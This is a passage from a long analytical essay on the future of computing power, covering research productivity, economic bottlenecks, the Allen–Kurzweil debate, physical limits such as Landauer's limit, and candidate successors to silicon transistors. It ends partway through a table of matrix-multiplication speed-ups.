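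Patent studies don't all agree. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, includes Funk and Owen-Smith's study of 2.9 million US patents, which found that patents had become less likely to overturn earlier technology since the late 1970s. The broader dispute is also unsettled, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) notes that critics have also challenged the alternative explanations for falling research productivity.

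These findings weaken the general claim that ideas are running out, but they do little to weaken it for transistors. Market failure could explain why a good invention never shows up in a country's productivity statistics, but it can't easily explain why the chips that companies sold took 18 times the research effort for the same percentage gain. If chip researchers now produce more patents than before, each patent must contribute less to the growth in transistor counts.

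### Bottlenecks between industries

Rising research costs make it more likely that some science will be late, but the supporting-science argument also requires that a late science hold back the fields that depend on it. The closest economic test is *Bottlenecks*, in which Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) tried to explain why US productivity had grown slowly since the 1970s despite rapid advances in computing and electronics. They hypothesized that an industry needs improvements in several inputs at once, so rapid progress in some achieves little while others lag.

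Batteries are one of their examples. Better software and sensors could not produce a practical electric car while rechargeable batteries were heavy and slow to charge. Nickel-based batteries made hybrid cars possible, and lithium-ion batteries later made fully electric cars and battery-powered drones possible. The transistor had removed an earlier bottleneck, the vacuum tube, which was bulky, fragile and slow. In both cases, the bottleneck held back more progress as the technologies around it improved.

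The size of the effect depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose a product has four inputs, and three double in quality while the fourth stays the same. The product's quality rises by 68% if it depends on the geometric average of the four, but not at all if it depends only on the worst input. The supporting-science argument holds only if the inputs combine in something close to the second way, while Acemoglu and colleagues look for any effect of imbalance beyond that of the average.

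They measured total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour, capital and other inputs don't explain, in 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For each industry, they calculated the average and the variance of its suppliers' TFP growth. The variance measures how unevenly growth was spread among the suppliers. If one supplier's TFP grows by 4% a year and another's doesn't grow, the average is the same as if both grew by 2%, but the variance is higher. If slow suppliers cause bottlenecks, an industry whose suppliers grow unevenly should grow more slowly than one with the same average and a lower variance.

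The data fitted the hypothesis. A doubling of the variance among an industry's suppliers was associated with TFP growth about 0.9 percentage points lower in that industry. The variance had also risen over time, and Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that if it had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level, US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast as it did between 1997 and 2007. That hypothetical growth rate was higher than the rate in either of the two previous decades in the 2023 draft, but only close to those rates in the version published in 2024. The worst bottlenecks included basic inorganic chemicals and electronic connectors.

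An outside cause might also slow an industry and its suppliers together. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and colleagues predicted the variance among American suppliers from differences in technological progress outside the United States, and got very similar results. They also found that an industry's growth was related to the current variance among its suppliers but not to the future variance.

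Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, dispute the data and the period that Acemoglu and colleagues chose. In most accounts, US productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, sped up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s. The data in the Acemoglu study look very different, and the study does not address these changes. This is a problem for its main result, since most of the decade from 1997 to 2007 falls within the period of faster growth.

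Fernald and Piga first corrected some anomalies in the original data, which made the apparent effect stronger. They then repeated the analysis with better data that divided the economy into fewer, broader industries, and found the opposite, that uneven progress among suppliers was "if anything, good for growth". They call the harmful effect an "intriguing conjecture". The broader categories may hide some bottlenecks because they average slow industries together with fast ones. Even so, the result is weak support for a general rule because it changes sign with the data.

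The study also measures industries, not sciences. An industry can have slow TFP growth because of poor management or weak demand, even while the science it relies on advances quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues came closest to testing sciences in a separate analysis of patents, where they treated the fields that a patent cites as its suppliers of ideas. Fields whose suppliers were unevenly inventive produced fewer patents. But patents record inventions, and much of the physics and chemistry behind a chip is never patented.

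Even if the result is right, it suggests that uneven progress slows growth by varying degrees rather than stopping it. It also doesn't show that computing was held back. Computing and electronics were among the fastest-growing industries in these data and helped make progress uneven. The slow growth was mostly in industries that combined computing and electronics products with less advanced ones.

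### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a version of the supporting-science argument about minds. *The Singularity Isn't Near*, their reply to Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045, accepted that computers might keep getting faster. But it argued that software as capable as a person would also require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition" (quoted in the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen*, 2011), which scientists had only begun to develop.

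Allen and Greaves expected this science to advance slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper researchers look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as writing that the neural structure of the brain was "getting harder" to understand as scientists learned more about it. *Existential risk from AI*, a page of notes on the debate, records their further point that breakthroughs in such fields come irregularly and "don't arrive when predicted". The brake resembles falling research productivity, but it applies to a single science and is not quantified.

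A week later, Kurzweil complained in *Kurzweil responds* (2011) that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title the essay played on. He compared technological progress to a gas, whose behaviour we can predict very precisely from the laws of thermodynamics even though we can't predict the path of a single molecule. Individual research projects, he argued, may be just as unpredictable while overall progress is regular. The comparison works best when many independent projects contribute a little each. It is much less convincing when all progress depends on one result, because there are no other projects to average over.

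Kurzweil's second reply addressed Allen's claim that every neural structure is unique. If that were true, Kurzweil argued, the brain's design would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes. But the design has to fit in the genome, and he estimated that it takes up only tens of millions of bytes there. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns. The genome limits how long a description of the brain's initial design can be, but the design could still be hard to understand, since even a short computer program can behave in ways that are very hard to analyse. Kurzweil conceded that experience and learning add a great deal of information.

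Kurzweil's most important point was that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions".

### How AI got around the science of cognition

Fifteen years later, AI systems hold conversations, write working software and solve difficult mathematical problems, although science still has no deep theory of human cognition. Developers built these systems mainly by training artificial neural networks, which borrow only loosely from the brain, on huge amounts of data with rapidly growing computing power. A wide range of abilities that once seemed to require a theory of the mind turned out not to need one, though Allen and Greaves may still be right that there will be no singularity by 2045.

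*Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a step-by-step reconstruction by AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of AI, distinguishes three routes in Allen and Greaves's essay: understanding the brain, copying it, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three and expected each to be slow, and they thought the complexity brake applied to AI research as well. AI Impacts objected that the essay gave no measurements of how fast either brain science or AI was advancing, so there was little basis for saying what either could reach by 2045.

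Their critics didn't predict the successful route much better. Cannon (2011) rightly argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can build such machines without understanding the mind, but Cannon had in mind scanning and simulating systems like the brain. Kurzweil expected brain research to supply methods for AI. As with EUV lithography, it was easier to predict that some alternative would work than to predict which one.

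The complexity brake may well be real. Brain science could be slowing down as Allen and Greaves described without holding back AI, because AI developers no longer depend on brain science. In 2011, even well-informed people misjudged which sciences AI would need.

The case applies only partly to hardware. AI developers made up for a missing theory largely with more computation, which the chip industry was supplying at falling prices. Chip makers can't use computation to make a mirror reflect a larger share of extreme ultraviolet light. They have got around some obstacles by other means, such as immersion lithography, but they have found no way around the thermal voltage that ended Dennard scaling. So a slow supporting science isn't enough to predict a stall in computing power. Predicting one also requires a reason to think no other route exists, and the most convincing reason would be a limit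 set by physics.

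## How far is today's hardware from the limits set by physics?

Physics would allow computing power to grow enormously, but today's chip technology has much less room for improvement. According to one model, silicon chips could become about 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than they were in 2022, which would take roughly 10 to 25 years at past rates of improvement. Going further would probably require a different kind of computer.

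### The least energy that erasing a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing information must release heat. The argument runs as follows:

1. A stored bit can be in either of two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one.
2. Entropy is S = k ln W, where W is the number of states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasure therefore lowers the bit's entropy from k ln 2 to zero.
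3. The laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state, so the erased information has to go somewhere. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that if it doesn't move to another part of the computer, it ends up in the microscopic motion of molecules, whose entropy rises by at least k ln 2.
4. Raising the entropy of surroundings at absolute temperature T by k ln 2 takes an amount of heat equal to kT ln 2.

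At room temperature this minimum, called Landauer's limit, is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Current chips use far more. According to figures collected in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. Moving data takes even more energy, about 200 million times the limit to send a bit across a chip and about 1.7 billion times to fetch one from a separate memory chip.

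Ordinary chips can't close this gap completely, because heat would flip their switches at random. If an energy barrier E holds a switch in place, the chance that heat flips it is roughly e^(−E/kT). With a barrier of only kT ln 2, that chance is one half. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview published by the AI research institute MIRI, DeBenedictis estimates that reliable switching takes 40 to 100 kT. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second. If a tenth of the transistors switched at each tick, barriers of 40 kT would allow about 60 errors a second, and barriers of 50 kT would allow one every six minutes.

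Experimenters have come much closer to the limit with single devices. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, stored a bit in the position of a whirlpool of current in a superconductor. According to Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, flipping the bit takes about five times as much energy as Landauer's limit. But the device works at −269°C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature. Even a perfect refrigerator would need enough energy to pump the heat out that it would cancel this advantage, and real ones need more.

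### How much better can silicon chips become?

Ho and colleagues estimated the highest energy efficiency that CMOS chips could reach. They counted two costs, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, and each is assumed to charge one wire. Q is the energy per switch, C the capacitance of a metre of wire, L the length of wire per switch and V the voltage. For operations on 4-bit numbers, they put N between 30 and 3,000. The low figure comes from a very simple multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high figure allows for control circuits and other overheads.

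| Quantity | Current chips | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules for a logic gate | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Capacitance per metre of wire (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Wire length per switch (L) | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage (V) | about 0.7 volts | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

If every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires use about the same amount of energy, together about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about half of what the middle values give, because when the two energies differ, the larger one makes up most of the total.

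The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. Assuming that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, Ho and colleagues concluded that efficiency has a 50% chance of levelling off before it improves another 207-fold. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times, which covers roughly one standard deviation on either side of that median. Under their model, there is therefore about a one-in-three chance that the true ceiling lies outside that range.

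The next table converts these figures into years at two rates. The faster rate is that of Nvidia's fastest data-centre chips since 2007. Ho and colleagues cite the slower rate for both computing in general since 2000 and GPUs doing 32-bit arithmetic.

| Improvement over the H100 | Doublings | Years if efficiency doubles every 1.57 years | Years if it doubles every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 9 | 15 |
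| 207-fold | 7.7 | 12 | 21 |
| 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 16 | 27 |

Counting from the H100's release in 2022, efficiency gains would end between 2034 and 2043 under the central estimate. The later date seems more likely, because some of AI chips' faster progress came from methods that designers can use only once. The 2024 B200 was only about one and a half times as efficient as the H100, a doubling every 3.6 years.

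The estimate depends heavily on some of its assumptions. Real chips save less energy from short number formats than Ho and colleagues assume. Nvidia's B300 performs about 1.3 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, so a direct comparison at 4 bits leaves room for a 370-fold improvement, even though the B300 is three years newer than the H100. A higher voltage would reduce the headroom, because the energy lost in wires rises with the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues cite an argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts to limit leakage and still deliver enough current. Using 0.5 volts, with the other quantities at their middle values, would cut the 207-fold improvement to about 80-fold. The model also includes only the short wires around the arithmetic circuits. Fetching one bit from separate memory now takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit operation, so the efficiency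 of complete systems could level off sooner unless they moved data less often.

Price-performance could keep growing for a time after efficiency reached its limit, because chips could still get cheaper. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computation at the H100's efficiency, and about 2,300 times as much if efficiency also improved 207-fold. With electricity prices unchanged, price-performance could not grow beyond that 2,300-fold gain, which would take about 19 years at the recent growth rate of 49% a year.

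The ceiling on a single training run is higher but could be reached even sooner. Ho and colleagues calculate that chips at the limit, using as much energy as the world consumed in 2021, could perform about 10³⁵ operations in a year. This is about 10 billion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. If training computation grew fivefold a year, it would reach that level by about 2037, though money and power plants would almost certainly run short first.

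### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate gives 1 if both its inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 0. Three different pairs of inputs give 0, so an output of 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1, which can be undone, so there is no minimum energy it must use. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be built from reversible operations.

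One gate that is enough for this has three inputs. Two pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the other two are both 1. If the third starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two, which the gate preserves. But old inputs and intermediate results pile up, and erasing them would release the heat that the gate avoided. A reversible computer can instead copy the final answer and then run its steps backwards, or "un-compute", to return its working memory to the starting state.

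For real chips, the main attraction of reversible computing is saving the energy that ordinary switching wastes. An ordinary gate takes charge from the power supply and dumps it, losing nearly all the energy as heat. A reversible circuit can change its voltages gradually and return much of the charge to the supply. But *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on design software for such circuits, explains that the charge has a path back only if the circuit un-computes its state. Erasing a bit in these circuits therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is thousands of times Landauer's limit.

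These savings require running the circuits more slowly. At half the speed, a reversible circuit loses roughly half as much energy per operation. Quanta Magazine (2025) suggests that this could suit AI, because developers can divide AI computations among many slow chips. At the H100's prices, replacing one chip with two at half speed would save $1,500 of electricity over five years but require another $30,000 chip. The method makes sense where power is scarce or chips are cheap. Reversible circuits also need extra parts for un-computing, and according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), converting an ordinary design would probably make the chip larger.

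Prototypes are still at an early stage. Vaire Computing, founded in London in 2021, has made a small test chip called Ice River. Its co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic was limited to simple circuits such as adders, while most of the work went into the resonator, which recovers energy. Kahn reported a 50% saving in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI says initial tests show* (May 2025). In tests that August, the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. A 30% saving makes a chip about 1.4 times as efficient, a gain ordinary chips make in a year and a half at the slower rate.

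FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of up to a 4,000-fold gain and reports that Vaire aims for a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. But in 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proofs of concept. Superconducting circuits have made more progress in reducing energy per operation. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites an eight-bit adder from 2019 that lost 24 kT per junction, less than the 40 kT that ordinary switches need for reliability. The adder, like the vortex memory, needs refrigeration.

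### The ultimate limits

Reversible computers would still face limits on speed and memory. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and this time gets shorter as the system's energy increases. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that used all its mass-energy for computing could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

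Nobody could build such a machine with any known technology. Its memory would resemble a plasma at a billion degrees, and correcting its errors could take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, and estimated that it could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, this is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd notes in *Computational capacity of the universe* that black holes reach the bound exactly. The ultimate laptop holds only about 10³¹ bits.

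Volkan Gurses compared such limits with current technology in *How far can we push computing?* (MIT Technology Review, October 2026). According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article, speed is roughly 35 orders of magnitude below its limit, while energy use is less than six orders of magnitude above Landauer's limit. The speed figure is consistent with the ultimate laptop's limit, since a leading AI chip performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations per second.

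A gap of 35 orders of magnitude is about 116 doublings, or more than 230 years of growth at one doubling every two years. If this were the only limit, growth over the next few decades would be practically indistinguishable from an exponential. But Lloyd calls Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and a large gap does not guarantee that engineers will find a way to approach the limit.

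A distant physical limit can have little bearing on when growth stops, as clock speeds show. In the late 1990s Pakvasa, Simmons and Tata calculated in *Relativistic Quantum Computing* that semiconductors could in principle run at up to about 1.5 million gigahertz. They considered even this barrier "in some sense illusory", because engineers could pass it by changing the technology. If clock speeds kept growing tenfold per decade, as they assumed for the sake of discussion, the barrier would not matter for about sixty years. Within a few years, heat had stopped the growth at around 3.5 gigahertz, roughly 1/400,000 of the calculated limit.

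This difference between the limits of a technology and the limits of physics also explains why experts can seem to disagree. Physics World warned in 2026 that progress in computation is "approaching saturation because of fundamental limits", while Gurses found those limits far away. Both can be right if the warning is about today's silicon chips. Koomey sees room to shrink switches further, but says that doing so will require changes in technology, organisation and business models.

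Silicon's limits are far from the limits set by physics, so computing power can keep growing after silicon stops improving, but only if other sciences supply a working replacement in time. The state of those sciences would hardly matter if silicon chips were already close to the limits of physics, because no discovery could help.

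## Which new technologies could take over from shrinking transistors?

At the end of 2026, no technology is ready to replace the silicon transistor the way the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. The option closest to production is stacking silicon transistors on top of one another, which could roughly double their density. Technologies with much larger potential gains either still need scientific advances or help with only certain problems.

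### Does a successor always arrive in time?

Kurzweil said in Edge's *The Singularity* that "every time one paradigm ran out of steam another took over". When engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further and still keep the vacuum, they turned to transistors. Kurzweil also argued that the pressure to develop the next technology increases as the end of the current one comes into view.

Around 2002 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over in 10 or 15 years, "in plenty of time before Moore's Law runs out". He considered carbon nanotubes a strong candidate, and in late 2007 he said a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the following year (Kurzweil, 2007).

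This forecast was half right. Manufacturers now stack circuits in layers, especially in memory, but they use silicon rather than molecules, and the circuits that calculate still mostly lie in a single layer. Transistor counts on ordinary processors now take about three years to double, so the old S-curve has started to flatten before a new one has taken over. This weakens a reply Kurzweil could make, that silicon has lasted longer than he expected and its successor is not yet due. AI chips have kept up their growth in computing power by other means, such as specialised circuits and numbers stored in fewer bits.

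Past successors also had an established market outside computing, which most of today's candidates lack. Telephone exchanges used relays, radios used vacuum tubes and hearing aids used transistors before computers did, so engineers already knew how to make these parts in quantity. Stacking and light have a similar advantage, because companies already sell stacked memory and send data through optical fibres. Nanotube transistors and quantum computers have no comparable market.

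### Stacking transistors

Manufacturers make today's three-dimensional products, such as the high-bandwidth memory beside AI processors, by bonding separately made chips together. The connections between the chips are micrometres wide, so relatively few fit. Building each layer of transistors directly on the one below would allow 10 to 100 times as many connections, according to *A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026).

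The design closest to production stacks only two layers. CMOS circuits need two types of transistor, one that switches on when the gate voltage is high and one that switches on when it is low. Chips normally place them side by side. In June 2026 IBM announced "nanostack", which puts one type above the other (IBM, 2026). According to IBM Research's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*, the company bonds two wafers with a thin insulating layer between them and offsets the upper transistors from the lower ones. Engineers can then choose the best channel material for each type.

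IBM says the method fits nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip the size of a fingernail, almost twice as many as its 2021 prototype. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) notes that this is IBM's own count, and that the "0.7 nm" in the technology's name is not a physical measurement. The near-doubling took five years, much slower than the pace of Moore's law.

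The other gains are projections. IBM expects either up to 50% more performance or 70% greater energy efficiency than the 2021 technology. A chip already at its cooling limit would therefore do about 1.7 times as much work, even with twice the transistors. The working circuit IBM reported was an inverter, or NOT gate, which normally needs just two transistors. IBM also reports a 40% improvement in SRAM, which would be valuable because TSMC's memory cells have not shrunk since 2020.

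IBM Research claims a larger gain for AI, estimating that a nanostack processor could perform 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times the 1,500 trillion of "popular" AI chips. IBM doesn't state the number format, so the comparison means little. Nvidia's B300 already exceeds 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers but reaches only half that on 8-bit numbers.

IBM expects nanostack production to start in five years at the earliest, after two other generations on its roadmap. The nanosheet's history suggests a longer wait. TechInsights' *IBM’s NanoStack Transformational or just another CFET* notes that IBM revealed the nanosheet, the basis of today's gate-all-around transistors, in 2014, and that it took more than ten years to arrive. A similar delay would put nanostack in the late 2030s.

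An earlier stacked design, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), has taken even longer and has yet to reach the market. The French laboratory CEA-Leti proposed it around 2006. The CFET also puts one type of transistor above the other, but manufacturers have to build both on the same wafer, which makes it hard to improve one without compromising the other. IBM, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and the Belgian research centre imec all worked on it, and TechInsights estimates that the research took two decades and billions of dollars. IBM gave up on the CFET in early 2024 to concentrate on nanostack. The pressure that Kurzweil described did produce an alternative, but about twenty years after the first proposal.

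### Building silicon upwards

Adding many layers of transistors is harder because of the heat used in manufacturing. Growing good silicon crystals and making fast transistors from them normally takes about 1,000°C, but once a chip has its first layer of transistors and metal wiring, anything above about 400°C would damage it.

In May 2026 a team led by Qing Cao at the University of Illinois reported a way round this problem. O'Boyle describes the process:

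1. The researchers add the elements that make silicon conduct while the silicon is still on a separate wafer, because this step usually takes more than 600°C.
2. They peel off a sheet of crystalline silicon no more than 10 nm thick.
3. A roller presses the sheet onto the finished circuits, to which it bonds at no more than 200°C. The sheet is flexible enough to follow the surface below, which helps to avoid gaps.
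4. They build transistors in the sheet. Ordinary transistors need different added elements in different places, but these use the same mixture throughout. The gate can still switch them off because the sheet is so thin.

The team made three layers of 625 transistors each, which carried about as much current for their size as ordinary silicon transistors. It also spread the six transistors of an SRAM cell over the three layers. *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the method made circuits up to three times smaller than flat ones.

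Between 98% and 100% of the transistors worked, which is impressive for a university laboratory but far from what a product needs. At 98%, about one in nine six-transistor SRAM cells would contain a faulty transistor (1 − 0.98⁶). Even one fault per million transistors would leave 100,000 faults on a chip with 100 billion. Live Science's *New 3D silicon chip stacks circuits on top of each other* says the big question is whether the method can get from the laboratory to commercial use. The team is preparing to try it in an industrial chip factory.

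### How far can stacking go?

Stacking can't easily replace shrinking as a source of exponential growth. Each doubling requires twice as many layers, so ten doublings from a single layer would take 1,024 layers. Shrinking made transistors cheaper because manufacturers got more of them from roughly the same number of steps. Each new layer adds steps, and each step could ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, 85% of 16-layer stacks work, but only 53% of 64-layer stacks do.

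Flash memory shows that tall stacks can be economical. Manufacturers sell flash chips with more than 200 layers, because they can etch one hole through many layers and form a column of memory cells inside it. But most flash cells are idle at any moment and produce little heat. Processor transistors switch constantly, so ten busy layers would give off ten times as much heat as one layer from the same area, unless each operation used less energy. Shorter connections reduce the energy per operation, but not tenfold.

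The blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* makes a similar point about high-bandwidth memory. Each extra layer costs more than the one before and sits farther from the processor, so beyond some height another layer is not worth its cost. Stacking could therefore provide a few more doublings of density, with smaller gains in energy efficiency and price.

### New channel materials

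Another option is to keep the transistor but replace the silicon in its channel. Thinner channels give the gate better control in very short transistors, but silicon conducts less well when it is only a few nanometres thick, because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. Some semiconductors naturally form smooth sheets one to three atoms thick. Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, are about a nanometre wide and let electrons through with very little scattering.

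Atom-thin materials could also make stacking easier. MIT News' *MIT engineers grow “high-rise” 3D chips* describes how a team led by Jeehwan Kim grew one type of transistor material on top of the other in December 2024, with no silicon wafer in between. According to MIT, this could double the density of a chip's semiconducting parts, and Kim thinks the method could produce tens or hundreds of layers.

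The difficulty is making billions of devices that behave alike. Without sorting, about a third of carbon nanotubes conduct like a metal, so a gate can't switch them off. If sorting left one such tube in a million, a chip with 100 billion single-tube transistors would contain 100,000 that never switched off. Manufacturers also have to line the tubes up and attach metal contacts that don't impede the current. Atom-thin sheets need good contacts too, and few defects across a whole wafer.

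The Illinois result weakens the case for new materials. One of their attractions was that manufacturers could add them to a finished chip without overheating it. Cao's silicon sheets now offer the same advantage, and transistors made from them carried at least three to four times as much current as earlier stacked devices made from other materials.

A new channel material would not bring back Dennard scaling, because the thermal voltage is the same in carbon as in silicon. Better channels could make transistors somewhat smaller and more efficient, but another long run of exponential growth would need a switch that works on a different principle.

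### Computing with light

Light can multiply and add without transistors. If a beam of brightness a passes through a filter that transmits a fraction b, it comes out with brightness a × b. A detector that collects several such beams adds their brightnesses. Matrix multiplication consists of these two operations, so an optical chip could do much of an AI system's arithmetic as light passes through it. Light also avoids the heat from electrical resistance, and beams of different colours can share one path.

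The main obstacles come from physics:

- **Storage.** Photons are difficult to store, as Perkowitz, in *The physics of novel computation*, points out. Optical processors therefore usually keep their data in electronic memory, and converting between light and electricity costs time and energy.
- **Switching.** Beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, so it is hard to build an optical switch in which one beam controls another.
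- **Precision.** A brightness can drift with temperature or vary from one chip to the next. To represent an 8-bit number, which has 256 possible values, the chip has to control brightness to about 0.4%.
- **Size.** Optical parts have to be about as large as the wavelength they carry. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* estimates that this makes them 10 to 100 times larger than transistors. If that refers to width, they take up 100 to 10,000 times the area.

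Light is nevertheless the most promising of the unconventional approaches, according to the same post, because a component that costs 10 times as much might carry 100 times the information. But the post also reports that optical computing start-ups have switched in recent years from building processors to building data links. Even *Let there be light* (Boykey Sidley, 2026), a column enthusiastic about the technology, says photonics has been "around the corner" since the first laser in 1960.

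Links are the more practical use of light because they need neither optical storage nor optical switches. An electrical signal loses much of its strength over a few metres, while light in a fibre loses almost none. Faster links would help AI systems, whose chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But if a program spends half its time waiting, even instant links could only double its speed, and further gains would have to come from the processors.

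### Quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, one for each possible string of n bits. For 50 qubits that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and one operation can change all of them. This is why people sometimes say a quantum computer tries every answer at once.

But reading the qubits yields only one string of n bits, and the probability of getting a given string depends on its amplitude. If a program simply tried every answer and then read the result, it would get a random one. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out, as overlapping waves can, while those of right answers reinforce each other. This is possible only when the problem has a structure the algorithm can use.

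The known speed-ups from quantum computers vary widely by task. Quantum computers could factor large numbers and simulate molecules exponentially faster than ordinary computers can with any known method. Searching through N possibilities with no pattern to exploit would take about √N steps instead of N, even with the best possible quantum method. No useful speed-up is known for much everyday software, which carries out a long series of simple steps.

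Even the square-root advantage is smaller than it looks. If error correction makes each quantum step take a million times as long as an ordinary one, the quantum computer is faster only when the search covers more than a trillion possibilities, the square of a million. Quantum computers also gain less from dividing up a search. Using 10,000 ordinary computers makes the search 10,000 times as fast, but using 10,000 quantum computers makes it only 100 times as fast, because each one's search time falls only by the square root of 10,000.

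Matrix multiplication in AI is another example. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and columns produces n² numbers, and an ordinary program needs all of them. A quantum computer would need at least about n² steps to read out the result, however quickly it did the calculation. Today's AI programs constantly load and read out large amounts of data, which quantum methods for AI therefore have to avoid.

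Errors are the main obstacle to building quantum computers. Heat and stray fields disturb qubits, so most designs need extreme cooling or careful shielding. If one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a program with a million operations will have about 1,000 errors. Error correction spreads the information of one reliable qubit over many unreliable ones, which makes a large machine far more expensive. Companies are nevertheless preparing to make quantum chips in larger numbers. IBM announced in 2026 that it planned to form Anderon, a business that would make quantum wafers for other companies.

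Quantum computers would add to ordinary computing power but could not continue its general growth, because they speed up only a few kinds of problem. Moore's law made almost every program faster. Doubling a quantum computer's qubits lets it tackle larger problems of certain kinds, but doesn't make it run a weather forecast or train a language model twice as fast. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* dismisses quantum computers as offering "small speedups in a few problems". It is right that the problems are few, but the speedups for factoring and molecular simulation are not small. Quantum computers might still contribute to general growth indirectly, if simulating molecules helped materials scientists to find better channel materials or photoresists.

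### Gains that need no new physics

Computers can also do more useful work without better transistors. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) uses "top" to mean software, algorithms and hardware design, and "bottom" to mean semiconductor physics and manufacturing. For decades programmers could write slow code because next year's chips would make up for it, so a lot of inefficiency has built up.

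A well-known example is a short program that multiplies two matrices. Mytton reports in *Paper notes* that rewriting it from Python, a popular and convenient language, in C made it 47 times as fast. Also adapting it to the processor made it 62,806 times as fast as the Python version.

Two members of the team have shown the same example in MIT lectures, with slightly different timings. Leiserson (2018) explains the steps in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, and Schardl (2023) gives the full series. The matrices each have 4,096 rows and columns, and multiplying them this way takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications.

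| Change to the program | Running time | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Python version | 21,042 seconds | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 seconds | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 seconds | 2.1 | 18 |
| Different order of calculation | 178 seconds | 6.5 | 118 |
| Automatic optimisation by the compiler | 55 seconds | 3.3 | 385 |
| All 18 cores instead of one | 3.0 seconds | 18 | 6,921 |
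| Division into small blocks | 1.3 seconds | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 seconds | 1.9 | 30,272 |
| The same instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 seconds | 1.8 | 53,292 |

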